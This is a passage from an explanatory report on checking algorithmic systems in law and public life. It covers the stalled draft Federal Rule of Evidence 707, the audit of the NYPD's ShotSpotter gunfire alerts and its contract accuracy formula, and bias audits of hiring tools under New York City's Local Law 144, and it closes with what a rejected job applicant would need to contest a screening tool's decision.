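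Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's latest draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice. A party could offer a developer's self-test as that other proof, but its usefulness would depend largely on whether judges insisted on tests by someone else.

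The rule is not in force. After public comment ended in February 2026, the committee decided in May not to recommend it for now, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, and the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

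If courts adopt the draft, it would help a defendant by requiring the other side to prove reliability and by giving the defence time to prepare. It would not give anyone access to source code or test data.

### ShotSpotter's 90% target

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire. When they pick up a possible shot, the company's staff listen to the recording, usually for less than a minute, and decide whether to alert the police. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used it since 2014. The company, now called SoundThinking, has described it as a "proven detection system" that is "faster and more accurate", according to the city's comptroller, quoted in ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*.

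The contract requires the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

This differs from sensitivity because it counts every alert as a real shooting, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts for fireworks, its score would have been 90%. The auditors didn't accuse the company of doing this, but the contract gave it no reason to avoid false alarms.

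The auditors counted how many alerts the police confirmed as shootings by finding evidence such as shell casings, video or a witness. In the eight months they sampled, the share ranged from 8% to 20%. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and couldn't determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Officers spent about 427 hours on alerts that they didn't confirm.

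The NYPD objected that this count reflects only the first investigation at the scene, and that later evidence may confirm more of the alerts. Smart Cities Dive reports that ShotSpotter also thought the auditors were using the wrong metrics. The NYPD's objection is reasonable. The share of alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were shots, to 95%, if all of them were. The police didn't record shootings that they confirmed later, but doing so would narrow this range. The company or the city could also fire test shots and set off fireworks at known times, and count the alerts.

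People who agree on the figures may still disagree about what the system is worth. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about outdoor shots, and nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Critics worry that false alarms send armed officers into minority neighbourhoods where no crime has occurred. An accuracy score can't determine how many such visits one faster response is worth. Residents who want to dispute the system's value can't check much themselves, because ShotSpotter doesn't reveal its sensors' exact positions, even to the police.

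The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract until the NYPD had evaluated the system more thoroughly, but the department disagreed. The New York City Comptroller later refused to register a renewal, citing breaches of the city's purchasing rules (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

### Hiring tools under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use such a tool to have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and to publish a summary of the audit. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, though the employer or the vendor usually pays for the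 audit.

The audit measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the screening tool was tested on 500 men and 500 women and marked 40 men and 30 women as suitable. The selection rates are 8% and 6%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

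The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable applicants. A program that picked 70 of the 1,000 applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, but would find only about seven of the 100 suitable ones. The law doesn't require impact ratios for age or disability either.

Many employers appear to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer without such a tool has no duties under it. An employer can also decide that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist human judgement and publish nothing. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has ignored it.

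The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of that enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

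### What an affected person needs

Suppose a hospital uses the screening tool and rejects a nurse's application. The tool's average score of 95% is of little use to her. She needs to know that a tool was used, which version, and its assessment of her. She can use a certificate to dispute an assessment such as "unlikely to meet this post's requirements", but not one such as "lacks diligence". She also needs to see the information the tool used, in case it misread her CV.

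The most relevant test result is how often the tool is wrong when it rejects someone like her. In the company's test, 40 of 930 rejections were wrong, or 4.3%. If 500 of the applicants were women and the tool rejected 470 of them, 25 wrongly, the rate for women was 5.3%. These rates are low because most of the applicants were unsuitable. The tool rejected half of the suitable women, and she should see that figure if she has good reason to think she is qualified.

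She can't be expected to check those numbers alone. A union, a regulator or a court-appointed expert could check them for many applicants at once, given access to the tool and the test records under a duty of confidentiality like the one in the New Jersey case. If they found a fault, the hospital should also reconsider the other applicants it had affected, whether or not those applicants had complained.

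Finally, she needs someone with the authority to change the decision, because running the tool again would give the same answer. If recruiters would split 60 to 40 on her application, there may be no error for an expert to find, and the hospital should have a person read the application and explain the choice.
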